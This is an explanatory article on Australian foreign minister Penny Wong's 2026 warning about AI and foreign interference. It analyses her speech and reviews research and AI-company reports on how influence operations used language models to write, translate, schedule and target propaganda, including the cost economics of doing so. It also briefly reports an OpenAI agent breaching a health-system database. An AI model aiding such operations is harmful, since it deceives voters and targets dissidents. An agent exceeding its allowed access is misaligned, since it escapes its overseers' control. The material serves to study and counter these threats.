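# Penny Wong's warning that AI makes foreign interference in Australian democracy faster and cheaper

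## What is foreign interference, and why does Australia treat it as a threat to democracy?

Foreign interference is covert, deceptive, corrupting or threatening activity by or for a foreign power, against the interests of the country where it happens. Australia first made it a crime in 2018, and the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, now says it is at extreme levels. On 24 November 2026 the foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the Senate that artificial intelligence makes it "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise", according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* (2026). How far she is right depends a good deal on what counts as interference, because much of it happens over the phone and in restaurants and campaign offices.

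### The official definition

*Countering Foreign Interference in Australia* (2024), a public guide from the Department of Home Affairs, defines foreign interference by two conditions. A foreign power must carry out the activity itself, or direct, subsidise or actively work with those who do. The activity must also involve a threat to a person or be "clandestine or deceptive and detrimental to Australia's interests". So a foreign official who openly threatens a student in Melbourne has committed foreign interference, while a secret act that involves no threat counts only if it also harms Australia's interests.

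The department illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A foreign power secretly tells someone in Australia to donate to a politician's campaign. The politician comes to like the donor and, when asked, agrees to take a position that suits the foreign power, without learning who was behind the money. The department says the foreign power and the donor have engaged in interference, but the politician has not. Nobody tells an outright lie, but the donor deceives the politician by leaving out the foreign power's role.

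Official definitions vary slightly. The Department of Home Affairs' *Defining foreign interference* also covers corrupting conduct, and counts hidden or dishonest acts when the people behind them intend to influence someone's political rights or undermine the national interest. Under the criminal law, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Espionage and foreign interference*, there must be a link to a foreign government or its proxy. Michael Kennedy, a professor of policing studies, complained in SBS News' *'Serious crime' or 'tiny risk'* that the term is "vague" and has no clear-cut definition. His complaint is fair for borderline cases, but the official definitions are more consistent than he allows, since all of them require a foreign power and some form of concealment or menace.

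### Influence, espionage and disinformation

Open persuasion by a foreign government is foreign influence. Australian officials don't object to it, and they point out that Australia does it too. In the Department of Home Affairs' *Countering foreign interference*, Ciara Spencer, the national coordinator on the subject, describes open, transparent and lawful efforts to sway other countries as a normal part of international life. An ambassador who signs a newspaper column urging Australia to drop a tariff is exercising influence. It becomes interference if the embassy instead pays a local commentator to publish the column and hide the payment, and the result damages Australia.

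Espionage is the theft of information for a foreign power. ASIO's director-general, Mike Burgess, gave an example in his annual threat assessment of June 2026 (reprinted in full in Gunaratna, 2026, *The changing Australian threat landscape*). A spy posing as a consultant approached an Australian official online, paid for two reports on Australia's relations with its Pacific neighbours, and then offered money for inside information on AUKUS, the defence partnership with Britain and the United States. The official grew suspicious and reported the contact. The spy wanted information, whereas foreign interference aims to change a decision or silence a critic. The two can overlap, as The Strategist's *Foreign interference is a threat to Australia* acknowledges. For instance, an intelligence service that learns about a politician's debts can later use them to apply pressure.

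Disinformation is a kind of content, and it can come from domestic or foreign sources. *Disinformation and Misinformation*, a factsheet from the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, the group of federal agencies that protects elections, defines it as knowingly false information designed to mislead. Misinformation is also false, but the person spreading it believes it or has made a mistake. One of the taskforce's examples of disinformation is a news site that claims to be based in Australia but operates from overseas.

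Misinformation and disinformation are hard to tell apart in practice. In May 2025 the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, found a Facebook post claiming that officials had lost six million ballot papers. The AEC lists the post in its *Disinformation register*, but says somebody probably misread turnout figures early in the count. By the taskforce's definitions, the claim began as misinformation, and the register entry names no foreign government. The taskforce also warns that partly true material can mislead when fake accounts amplify it, which doesn't fit well with its definition of disinformation as false information. A more workable definition is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive.

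Researchers also use the term "influence operation" for a coordinated effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. An influence operation is a form of foreign interference when a foreign power runs it against Australia's interests, but a domestic lobby could run one too.

### What interference looks like on the ground

A large part of what ASIO describes is pressure on individuals, especially migrants and their families, though disinformation gets much of the public attention. In the June 2026 speech, Burgess described a man in Australia whom a foreign regime has pursued for ten years, demanding that he return to his birthplace over unspecified corruption allegations. Officials rang him late at night, and one came to Australia posing as a tourist to escort him back. When he still refused, the regime detained and interrogated his relatives. A family member then flew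 over to try to resolve the matter, and officials let that person go home only after extracting a promise to file reports on the man, who still has not returned.

ASIO calls this coerced repatriation. Burgess said at least five regimes had targeted people in Australia in this way, up from the four he had mentioned a year earlier. He said one country had coerced at least eight people into leaving in 2023. Five of the eight were citizens or permanent residents, and three never came back. He thinks the true number is much higher, because victims are usually too frightened to report it. Foreign services also hire local private investigators and lawyers, sometimes without telling them who the client is, to find people and pass on threats.

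Foreign governments can also interfere less visibly, through politics and the media. Besides the covert donation, the Department of Home Affairs describes a newspaper whose board members have undisclosed ties to a foreign government and pressure the editors to stop covering a subject. Building this kind of influence can take years, and its only visible result may be that a story isn't published.

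Foreign interference also takes place online. In November 2025 Burgess said that ASIO was investigating pro-Russian social media influencers who condemned Australia's support for Ukraine and posted inflammatory commentary on anti-immigration protests and pro-Palestinian marches. Arab News' *Australian spy chief says 'state sanctioned trolls' sowing social discord* reports that he called them "state-sanctioned trolls". According to SBS News, they worked with an offshore media organisation that Burgess said "almost certainly receives direction from Russian intelligence".

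### Where AI could come in

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It can make deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A fake persona is an online account that presents an invented person as real. People created fake personas before generative AI, with as little as a stolen photograph and a made-up name, but the software can now generate the face, the life story and a steady run of posts.

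Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Customers mostly use these models through the company's own service, so the company can look for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer then has no control over what they do with it. A foreign intelligence service that wants to avoid notice therefore has a reason to prefer an open-weight model, even if it is somewhat weaker.

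AI tools most plainly affect online operations, since these consist of words, pictures and invented people. They affect approaches like the fake consultant's almost as much, because software can produce the convincing profile and fluent correspondence in the target's language that used to take a trained officer's time. AI could also help foreign governments find and watch people abroad. Burgess (2025), in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, expected AI and "deeper online pools of personal data", which foreign services can collect and analyse, to enable espionage and interference. A regime hunting a dissident may find AI more useful for sorting through that data than for making deepfakes.

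AI looks less useful for the other kinds of interference. Software might suggest which politician to court and draft the first message, but somebody still has to move the money and win the politician's trust. Detaining a man's relatives still requires police. Burgess described the ten-year pursuit and the AUKUS approach without mentioning AI, and both look workable without it. A claim that AI transforms "interference" is therefore probably true of only some of these activities.

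### How the subject reached the centre of politics

Foreign interference is seen as a threat to democracy mainly because it is concealed. Voters can't discount a foreign government's argument when the person making it poses as a fellow Australian. Threats also harm democracy by driving people out of public debate, even when no votes change. The Department of Home Affairs gives the invented example of Jesse, who attends a lawful protest in an Australian city, is harassed online afterwards, learns that authorities overseas have threatened his family, and starts to censor himself. The police say that harm from interference may not become apparent for many years. This delay is a reason to take interference seriously, but it also makes official claims about its scale hard for outsiders to test, especially since ASIO often declines to name the countries involved.

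These worries became prominent in Australian politics in 2017, and at first they were about China. That year the ABC and the Fairfax newspapers reported on efforts by the Chinese state and its supporters to gain influence in Australian politics and universities. Beijing denied the allegations. In December the Labor senator Sam Dastyari announced that he would leave parliament after a series of reports about his dealings with a Chinese political donor. The prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, introduced legislation on foreign interference the same month.

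Parliament passed two main laws in June 2018. The National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Act created the first foreign interference offences in Australian history (Ross, 2025, *The Weight of a Word*), and the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act set up a public register. Concern kept growing. In February 2025, Burgess said that espionage and foreign interference had overtaken terrorism as ASIO's priority earlier in the decade, although terrorism had since rejoined them as a priority.

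In the same speech he asked whether an attack on a synagogue would be terrorism, communal violence or foreign interference, and said it could be all or none of these. Six months later, on 26 August 2025, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that ASIO had concluded that Iran directed at least two arson attacks in Australia, one on the Lewis Continental Kitchen in Sydney and one on the Adass Israel Synagogue in Melbourne. Australia expelled the Iranian ambassador.

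In June 2026, Burgess said that an Australian citizen living in Iran had orchestrated the Sydney arson attack, and that a former Australian resident living in Iraq had directed the one in Melbourne. He described the citizen as a senior agent of the Quds Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Both organisers worked through a chain of proxies that included criminals based in Australia. Nobody died, but Burgess said he worried that a foreign government would one day kill an Australian in Australia. This is the gravest case of interference that the government has made public.

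### Penny Wong and the limits of her office

Wong is a Labor senator from South Australia who has been foreign minister since Labor won office in May 2022. The transcript of *The Hawke Lecture* (Wong, 2024) also lists her as Leader of the Government in the Senate, which makes her one of the most senior figures in the cabinet. In her *AIIA Gala Dinner Keynote Address* (Minister for Foreign Affairs, 2025), she summed up her first three years in the job under the headings of region, relationships and rules, and said resilience was becoming a more critical priority.

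Wong's powers over interference mostly concern Australia's dealings with other countries. The foreign affairs department takes complaints about the conduct of foreign diplomats in Australia and keeps the list of people and organisations under Australian sanctions. A foreign minister can summon an ambassador or negotiate joint action with other governments. Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs and Cyber Security, is responsible for domestic security. He speaks for the government in the Department of Home Affairs' *First ever analysis of foreign interference and espionage threats*, and his department houses the centre that coordinates the national response. Wong does not run police investigations or regulate social media platforms or AI companies in Australia.

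The Iran case shows how the work is divided. ASIO traced the attacks to Tehran, police pursued suspects in Australia, and the government expelled the ambassador as the diplomatic part of the response. Wong's November 2026 speech on AI also approached the issue through diplomacy. Reuters' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* (2026), published the day before, previewed the speech as an account of Australia's changing approach to foreign policy, with interference as one concern among many.

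## What did Penny Wong say, and what did she leave unsaid?

Wong gave the address, titled "Securing Australia's future in a changing world: Australian foreign policy for a new era", on a Tuesday. In 35 minutes she covered the American alliance, China's ambitions, Australia's neighbours and the troubles of the United Nations. She also devoted a section to AI, including a few sentences on foreign interference.

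The News International's *Australia eyes AI as major foreign policy challenge to gobal democracy* (2026) reports that her office released excerpts a day early, so some of the lines in circulation come from previews of the speech. This mostly makes no difference. Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026), from China's state news agency, quotes her in the chamber on "the foundations and the dimensions" of power, and the version Reuters had the day before lacks only the second "the". The preview and the speech differ more on interference, which affects what she can fairly be said to have claimed.

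### The six shifts

Wong built the speech around six changes in the world, including technological change. Reuters listed the others as changes in how the United States and China see their interests, the rise of middle powers, more frequent use of force and coercion, and the growing difficulty of getting countries to act together. This list covers the other five only if the American and Chinese changes are counted separately.

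Her view of the great powers connects these points. The Queenslander's *Australia urged not to abandon US in changing order* (2026), an advance report from the news agency AAP, reports her as saying that the great powers have become willing to use their power without accepting the limits that make international order possible. In her view, countries like Australia therefore need more partners and should keep the American alliance while they look for them.

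Wong first presented AI as a source of national power. She told the Senate that AI and other new technologies were spreading faster than any earlier revolutionary technology, and were changing economies and armed forces in ways nobody could fully foresee. She did not want the race to build frontier AI to reward "speed over prudence". According to Xinhua's report of the delivered speech, she said avoiding that would require trust between countries, cooperation when something goes wrong, and a global response proportionate to the technology.

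Earlier that month, Reuters noted, Australians had also learned that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had breached a database belonging to the country's health system. The government responded by promising tougher regulation, which Wong mentioned in the excerpts. Reuters did not report any foreign government involvement in the breach, so it doesn't support her warning about foreign interference.

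### The sentences on interference

Information Age has the fullest account of this passage as Wong delivered it. She began by saying that technology was already changing how countries fight wars, how people manipulate information and "how foreign actors can interfere in our societies", and that the threat of interference was becoming more sophisticated. She then said AI was making interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise".

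In the first of these sentences, Wong makes one claim about technology and another about sophistication, but doesn't say how they are connected. Information Age connected them in its summary, where it wrote that AI is "enabling" the more sophisticated interference. That is probably what Wong meant. But foreign services could also be getting more sophisticated without AI, because they have learned from experience, hired better people or started using local proxies, as Iran did in the arson attacks of 2024.

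"Our societies" is also broader than the wording in the previews, which paraphrased Wong. Reuters wrote that AI tools would make interference in Australia's democracy easier, and The News International wrote of democratic institutions. Evidence for a claim about democracy in the narrow sense would come from election campaigns and parliament, while a claim about society also covers threats against migrants and their families. Official definitions of interference cover both, so the wording Wong delivered fits them better.

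The three comparatives each leave something open.

In the reported passage, Wong warned that AI makes foreign interference faster, but she did not distinguish between writing posts and courting a politician. Software speeds up the first far more than the second.

"Cheaper" could refer to the cost of each attempt at interference or the cost of each success, and Wong gave no figure for either. The first can fall without the second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign service cuts the cost of running a fake persona by nine-tenths, but Australians become so wary of strangers online that only one persona in twenty succeeds, down from one in two. Each success would then cost the same as before. Defenders can also buy the same software. Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, told a parliamentary committee in October that AI could improve the detection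 of threats, according to Information Age.

"Harder to recognise" is the most interesting of the three because it depends so much on who is looking. A voter has little to go on except the post itself, while a platform or an intelligence agency can check account records, payments and posting times, and may have human sources. A fake persona made with AI could therefore fool nearly every voter while the operation stayed visible to investigators. The News International paraphrased Wong's phrase as "harder-to-detect", which sounds like a claim about the investigators, whereas "recognise" is closer to the experience of the person reading the post.

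Once an account is recognised as fake, someone still has to establish who is behind it, which is called attribution. McCartney's submission is more directly relevant to this than Wong's speech. He thought that easier access to AI tools would probably make state-sponsored activity, ordinary crime and broader influence campaigns harder to tell apart. If he is right, it could be hard to identify the foreign power responsible even when its activity is easy to notice.

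Wong's terms "more sophisticated" and "cheaper" may describe different operations. One foreign service might use AI to refine its approach to a single official. Another might use it to flood social media with poor material, hoping that some of it works. Each would support part of what Wong said, but they would require quite different defences.

### Who, and on what evidence?

Wong blamed "foreign actors". In Information Age's account of the passage, she names no country, intelligence service or company. Elsewhere in the speech she named the United States and China as great powers that now compete with less regard for the guardrails that once kept them from conflict. She was describing their rivalry there, so it would be a mistake to read the interference passage as an accusation against either country.

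The government is not always this cautious, since it has named Iran. Wong did not explain her caution, but diplomacy is one plausible explanation. 葉 (2026) reported in *防境外勢力干預民主 澳洲將AI列為國安重大挑戰*, a Chinese-language news article, that Australia and China had agreed to hold talks on AI after the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the excerpts from her speech, Wong also called AI safety a shared, global endeavour. Accusing Beijing in the same speech would have made those talks harder. Or she may have wanted to describe a capability that any government can now buy, in which case naming countries would only have made the warning go out of date sooner.

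Reuters reported in its preview that Wong would issue the warning "citing recent foreign disinformation operations". Reuters did not identify the operations, and none appears in Information Age's account of the delivered passage. Neither report links the warning to the pro-Russian influencers whom Burgess described in November 2025, although that case was public and fairly recent. The influencers would also be an odd example for a point about AI, since they were real people with followings of their own.

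A recent disinformation campaign shows that foreign powers are still trying to deceive Australians. It supports Wong's claim only if the operators used AI and there is some reason to think that AI saved them time or money or helped them to hide. Even then, it supports the claim only as it applies to disinformation.

People who accept the warning based only on the reported passage are taking it on trust. It may still be right. Ministers often draw on classified briefings that they can't quote, and a foreign policy address is a poor place for a technical demonstration.

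### Which of the threats were interference?

Wong listed foreign interference alongside other dangers. Information Age quotes her saying that cyberattacks had become more frequent and dangerous, and that countries were turning trade, investment, shipping lanes, food security, undersea cables and critical minerals into weapons. Critical minerals, such as rare earths, are materials that manufacturers need and only a few countries supply. Most of these dangers are not usually foreign interference. The table applies the Department of Home Affairs' test (a foreign power, plus either a threat or harmful concealment) to hypothetical cases.

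| What Wong named | When it would be foreign interference | When it would be something else |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A foreign service steals a candidate's emails and leaks them under a false name | Criminals lock a hospital's files for ransom, or a foreign service steals secrets and keeps them, which is espionage |
| Manipulated information | A foreign government spreads a false story through accounts that pose as Australian | The same government publishes the story on its own broadcaster, or Australians invent it themselves |
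| Trade | Officials privately threaten an exporter's family unless he lobbies Canberra for them | A government openly puts a tariff on Australian wine |
| Investment | A foreign power buys into a newspaper through a front company and steers its coverage | A foreign company buys a mine under its own name |
| Shipping lanes and food security | Few realistic cases | A navy closes a strait, or a government halts grain exports |
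| Undersea cables | A foreign ship secretly cuts a cable on its government's orders | An anchor breaks a cable by accident |
| Critical minerals | A foreign power secretly funds a protest campaign against a rival's mine | A government openly restricts its exports |

An attack on a cable would be secret, foreign and harmful, so it meets the department's test for interference, but most people would call it sabotage because it wouldn't change anyone's opinion or silence anyone. The test is broad enough that a minister could correctly describe many hostile acts as interference. Wong kept the list separate from her sentence on interference, which was clearer than combining them.

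AI's role varies just as much across the list. It is plainly relevant to manipulated information and some cyberattacks, but a government needs only a regulation to stop exporting rare earths. The length of the list therefore makes the speech more urgent but doesn't support its claim about AI.

### What she had said before

Wong had spoken about interference and about AI before November 2026. In her address to the Australian Institute of International Affairs a year earlier, she put interference under the heading of resilience and treated protection against it as a form of deterrence. Open Forum's *From three strands to four Rs* describes her reasoning that a cohesive society, trusted institutions and strong defences against interference make Australia a harder target, and so "raise the costs" for any state that wants to coerce it.

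In light of that argument, the word "cheaper" in the 2026 speech matters more than it first seems to. If Australia deters interference by making it expensive, and AI makes it cheaper, then the same defences deter less than they did. Wong did not spell this out in the reported passages. But while AI lowers what a foreign power pays to run an operation, it doesn't obviously reduce the penalties that power faces when Australia catches it, expels its diplomats and publishes the details. Those penalties could still deter interference, provided that Australia can work out whom to punish.

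In July 2026 Wong was in Manila for a meeting of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. AAP's *Minister vows 'single power' won't set country's future* previewed a speech there in which she was to say that AI was reshaping "the foundations of our societies and the nature of conflict". In the Senate in November, she used the first half of that line almost word for word but replaced the second half with a longer passage on war, manipulated information and interference. She seems to have been working an existing theme into a larger speech rather than responding to a new discovery, although a new discovery could have prompted the addition.

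### Why a speech and not a white paper

Australian governments have usually set out their foreign policy in a white paper, a long official document that departments take months to draft. The last one came out in 2017. According to 葉, Wong chose a speech because white papers go out of date too quickly.

The history of foreign policy white papers supports her position. *Penny Wong and the unlamented death of the foreign policy White Paper*, published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, two days after the speech, reviews the earlier attempts. The first, in 1997, tried to look 15 years ahead in nearly 100 pages, but the Asian financial crisis overtook it almost at once. The 2003 paper was about twice as long and served largely to justify the invasion of Iraq, which began a month later. Labor's only attempt, on the "Asian century", came out in 2012 and ran to 320 pages even after officials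 had cut it during drafting. The writer doubts that any official has taken the 2017 edition off the shelf in years.

A speech is shorter than a white paper and a minister can revise it in her next one, which is an advantage when the subject is AI. Anything a white paper had said in 2017 about machine-generated text would be useless as a guide today. The Lowy Institute writer also likes the choice of parliament as the venue, because it displays Australia's democracy, and complains that Australians debate the distant future while nobody takes responsibility for the present.

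But a speech on the whole of foreign policy has room for only a few sentences on interference, while a white paper has room for a few pages, with cases and some account of how the government knows what it claims. Even in a few sentences, Wong could have named an operation. The accountability that the Lowy writer hopes for depends on claims that somebody can check later. In 2028 a senator could ask whether the government had passed the AI safeguards that Wong promised, but would struggle to check whether interference had become cheaper, because Wong didn't say what it cost when she gave the speech.

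### How people received it

Previews of Wong's speech differed in emphasis. Reuters opened with AI, while the AAP preview in The Queenslander opened with her warning against abandoning the United States and did not mention AI. On the day of the speech, The Point's *Wong pleads for Australians not to abandon the US* (2026), a live political blog, also focused on the alliance in its headline. The blog also covered other news, including the government's attempts to get bills through the Senate before the end of the year.

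Foreign policy analysts responded in the same way. The sharpest criticism came on 2 December in the Lowy Institute's *Hug and hope is still Australia's alliance mantra*. Wong had claimed to have created a "new foreign policy". The essayist grants her some of that, citing steadier relations with China and new agreements in the Pacific and Southeast Asia, but thinks the core of the speech was an old assumption that America will carry the load. Wong named four pillars of policy: the region, relationships, rules and resilience. The alliance was not among them, yet she talked mostly about the United States when she discussed relationships. The essayist also accuses her of attacking a straw man by criticising people who want to leave the alliance for the sake of autonomy, when the serious critics want more autonomy inside it.

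One line of that essay is relevant to interference. It sums up Australian policy as staying close to the neighbours while avoiding serious offence to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The steps Australia has taken against Iran don't contradict this hostile summary, since it is about offending Trump and Xi. If the summary is even half right, it helps explain why Wong would warn about "foreign actors" without naming any. The essayist makes a similar complaint about the passages on China, where Wong pointed out that Beijing wants to reshape the international order in its own interests but, according to the essayist, didn't analyse what that would mean for Australia.

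Xinhua's report was entirely about technology. It covered the race to build frontier AI, Wong's call for trust between countries and the new Australian safeguards, but left out her sentences on interference. A short news item has to leave out most of a 35-minute speech, so the omission may mean nothing. Still, Reuters put the interference warning in its first paragraph.

Neither Reuters nor Information Age carried an opposition reply to Wong's warning about interference. That may be because the Coalition, now in opposition, introduced the foreign interference laws itself and has little reason to dispute the threat. Its quarrel with the government over AI was about copyright. The News International reported that opposition lawmakers were criticising possible copyright exemptions for technology companies, while business groups wanted clearer rules under the Digital Duty of Care, a pending online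 safety law.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, gave the most direct response on AI. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, agreed with Wong that AI is a security issue but objected to her ambition to shape the world's rules for it, as Australia had helped to do for nuclear weapons and online safety. "But you can't shape a technology you can't operate," he said. Ten days earlier, a single fault at Microsoft had disrupted the federal police, ASIO, the postal service and health services. Since then, the hardware chain Bunnings had announced plans to cut 40 per cent of its technology team and send the work overseas, and Qantas was cutting 850 corporate jobs in an outsourcing deal.

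Ralston speaks for people whose jobs are at stake, and some of his examples are stronger than others. It is hard to see how Bunnings' staffing affects Australia's standing in negotiations over frontier AI. Countries have also helped write rules for weapons they never built, as they did with non-proliferation, which Wong herself cites. The Microsoft fault is a better example. Although it was an accident, it hit the agencies that investigate foreign interference, and they could only wait for an American company to repair its software.

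## How does AI make interference faster, cheaper and harder to recognise?

Wong gave no figures for how much faster, cheaper or harder to recognise AI makes interference, but researchers have measured parts of each effect. Most of their evidence concerns online influence operations, because posts and articles leave a public record, unlike a phone call to a dissident. The evidence is strong that AI makes producing content faster and cheaper, but much weaker for the rest of an operation. AI has also made fakes harder for readers to recognise, although investigators can still use many of their old clues and have gained some new ones.

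### The stages of an operation

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) divide such an operation into four stages. The operators write a false news article, create social media accounts to spread it, post about it from those accounts, and reply to the posts to make the public seem interested. In practice, the operators also have to choose a theme, translate material for foreign audiences and measure the results.

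Much of what outsiders know about AI's role in interference comes from reports that AI companies publish on customers they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, whose operators included governments, state media, private firms and an exiled opposition movement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four more, including a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff. Across these cases and a Russian-linked website that academics have studied, operators found some use for AI at every stage.

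| Stage | What operators have used AI for | What still takes people, time or money |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a theme | Scoring news stories for usefulness, drafting campaign plans | Deciding what the foreign power wants |
| Writing | Articles, comments and headlines in batches | Checking drafts, if quality matters |
| Translating | Publishing in many languages at once | Catching phrases that no local would use |
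| Building fake personas | Faces, biographies, invented reporters | Gaining followers and a believable history |
| Posting | Code that uploads and schedules material | Replacing accounts that platforms remove |
| Replying | Comments on real users' posts, sometimes whole conversations | Winning the trust of someone who matters |
| Measuring | Dashboards and summaries of each channel's activity | Finding out whether anyone changed their mind |

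AI speeds up writing and translation the most. A Kenyan operator had Anthropic's model, Claude, turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 posts, and one person in Bangladesh used it to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Both campaigns appear to have been domestic, not foreign interference, but a foreign service could use the same methods. Researchers at Reset Tech and Check First counted 587 pieces of content from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, in eight months. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the operators made most of them with AI.

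For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India who create political content or defend against it. Efficiency was also a main concern in these interviews. They concluded that attention to deceptive deepfakes has overshadowed these more ordinary uses of AI.

Finding an audience hasn't sped up in the same way. In one Russian-linked case, OpenAI saw a user generate seven posts for X with a single prompt, and found six of them on six different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Six posts are a small sample and their wording differed, but follower numbers are by far the most likely explanation for the gap. An account with 600,000 followers usually takes years to build or a lot of money to buy.

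The same limit applies to private approaches, because a model can draft the first email quickly but the official still decides whether to reply. OpenAI banned a few accounts, probably in China, that had drafted emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The tactic resembles that of the fake consultant who approached an Australian official about AUKUS. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone sent the emails or answered them.

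### One propaganda site before and after AI

The best measurement of speed comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which compared what the website DC Weekly published before and after its operators adopted AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation.

The researchers had an unusually clear date for the change in how the site produced its articles. Until 20 September 2023, it copied stories word for word from a few outlets, chiefly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced their names with its own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers collected a nearly complete archive before the BBC exposed the site that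 December, and analysed the 22,889 articles the site had published since April.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They say they can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, such as new staff.

AI probably increased output by giving the operators more material to work with. It can't have saved them much typing, because copying and pasting is already about as fast as publishing gets. Before the switch, they depended on outlets that already had the slant they wanted, which published a limited number of stories. Afterwards, they could take an ordinary Fox News story, or a Russian report that needed translating, and use the model to add the slant. Some published articles accidentally included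 scores generated by the model, which suggests that it also helped to pick the stories.

The range of topics also seems to have widened, though one measure of this is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated how evenly the article was spread across them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They call this almost double, but it is an increase of about 55 per cent. The score also measures the mix of topics within a typical article, so a site that ran one story purely about guns and the next purely about trade would score low, however varied its overall coverage.

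The change of sources is better evidence, and so is a separate test in which software rated how much each article was about a given subject. Between June and October, the average rating rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. War broke out between Israel and Hamas during that period, but both increases remained large after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

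The site published more after it began using AI, and people in a survey experiment found articles from that period as persuasive as the earlier ones, which were stolen partisan journalism. They also found the site just as credible. These results don't show that the articles changed how anyone voted.

Most of these articles were there to make the site look real. DC Weekly succeeded with a dozen or more invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, which the researchers describe as carefully crafted. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. AI's main contribution was the thousands of passable articles on other topics that surrounded the yacht story. It may also have helped the operation recover, since several near-copies of the site appeared in the months after the BBC's report.

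### What a post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Micah Musser, 2023), written at Georgetown University when such models were new, examines when a propagandist saves money by having a worker review AI drafts instead of writing posts. Its prices are out of date, but its reasoning still holds.

A worker who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour costs *w/L* a post. Suppose the same worker can review drafts *a* times as fast as writing them, each draft costs *c* to generate, and a share *p* of the drafts is good enough to use. AI is then cheaper whenever

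(*w/aL* + *c*) / *p* < *w/L*

Because generating a draft costs so little, the condition is approximately *a* > 1/*p*. If the worker can review four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, AI saves money when more than about a quarter of the drafts are usable.

Musser took wages and workloads from press reports on Russian troll farms, where staff earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and produced roughly 5 to 25 posts in that time. Writing a post by hand cost 44 cents on average. Nobody had measured how quickly a propagandist can review AI drafts, so Musser drew on studies of programmers and assumed that reviewing was two to ten times as fast as writing. Across 10,000 combinations of these figures, AI broke even on average when 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, and a highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent. In a campaign of ten million posts, a model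 that produced usable drafts 75 per cent of the time would save more than $3 million.

These averages hide a lot of variation. The table applies the formula to two imaginary workers. The second resembles the staff of Cyber Front Z, a Russian operation that expected 200 comments a shift and paid less than $3 an hour.

| | Slower, better-paid writer | Fast, low-paid commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $10 | $2 |
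| Posts written by hand in an hour | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of a handwritten post | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| AI drafts reviewed in an hour | 50 | 60 |
| Cost of reviewing a draft | $0.20 | $0.033 |
| Cost of generating a draft | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Share of drafts that are usable | Half | Half |
| Cost of a usable AI post | $0.42 | $0.087 |
| Saving on content | 79% | 13% |
| Saving on the whole operation, if content is 30% of the budget | 24% | 4% |

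The first worker reviews ten times as fast as they write, the highest ratio Musser allowed for. The second already writes a comment every three minutes, so AI can save them little time.

The last row matters most for Wong's claim. If content makes up 30 per cent of the budget, even free content would cut the operation's cost by at most 30 per cent. That share is an assumption, but Musser thought that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. Other expenses have nothing to do with text. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, had drawn up plans for campaigns in Africa that included recruiting local agents and organising large events. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

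But AI can also reduce some of the other costs. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and then score the staff's articles to help decide whom to fire. Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude for manuals and planning documents that, in Anthropic's judgement, would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Musser's model covers only content, so it leaves out these savings.

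Cheaper models have done little to lower the cost of reviewed posts, because nearly all the money goes on review. Even if generation were free, the first worker's usable post would still cost 40 cents. Publishing every draft unread would cut that to about a cent. In 2023 Musser expected most operators to keep a human in the process to maintain quality. Some have since largely stopped doing so, including the Bangladeshi operator, whose system ran with little supervision and queued videos months ahead.

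Few later dollar estimates are available to compare with Musser's. Williams and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models can produce election disinformation at far lower cost than traditional methods, but Wack and colleagues could only count DC Weekly's articles because they could not see its financial accounts.

Lower costs may matter more for newcomers than for states that already run troll farms, because a foreign government that could never have staffed such an operation can now hire a firm to run one. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer disinformation services. Anthropic has since traced about 70 fake news sites to a French digital advertising agency, which had published at least 8,913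 articles in some 20 languages and changed its politics to suit the audience.

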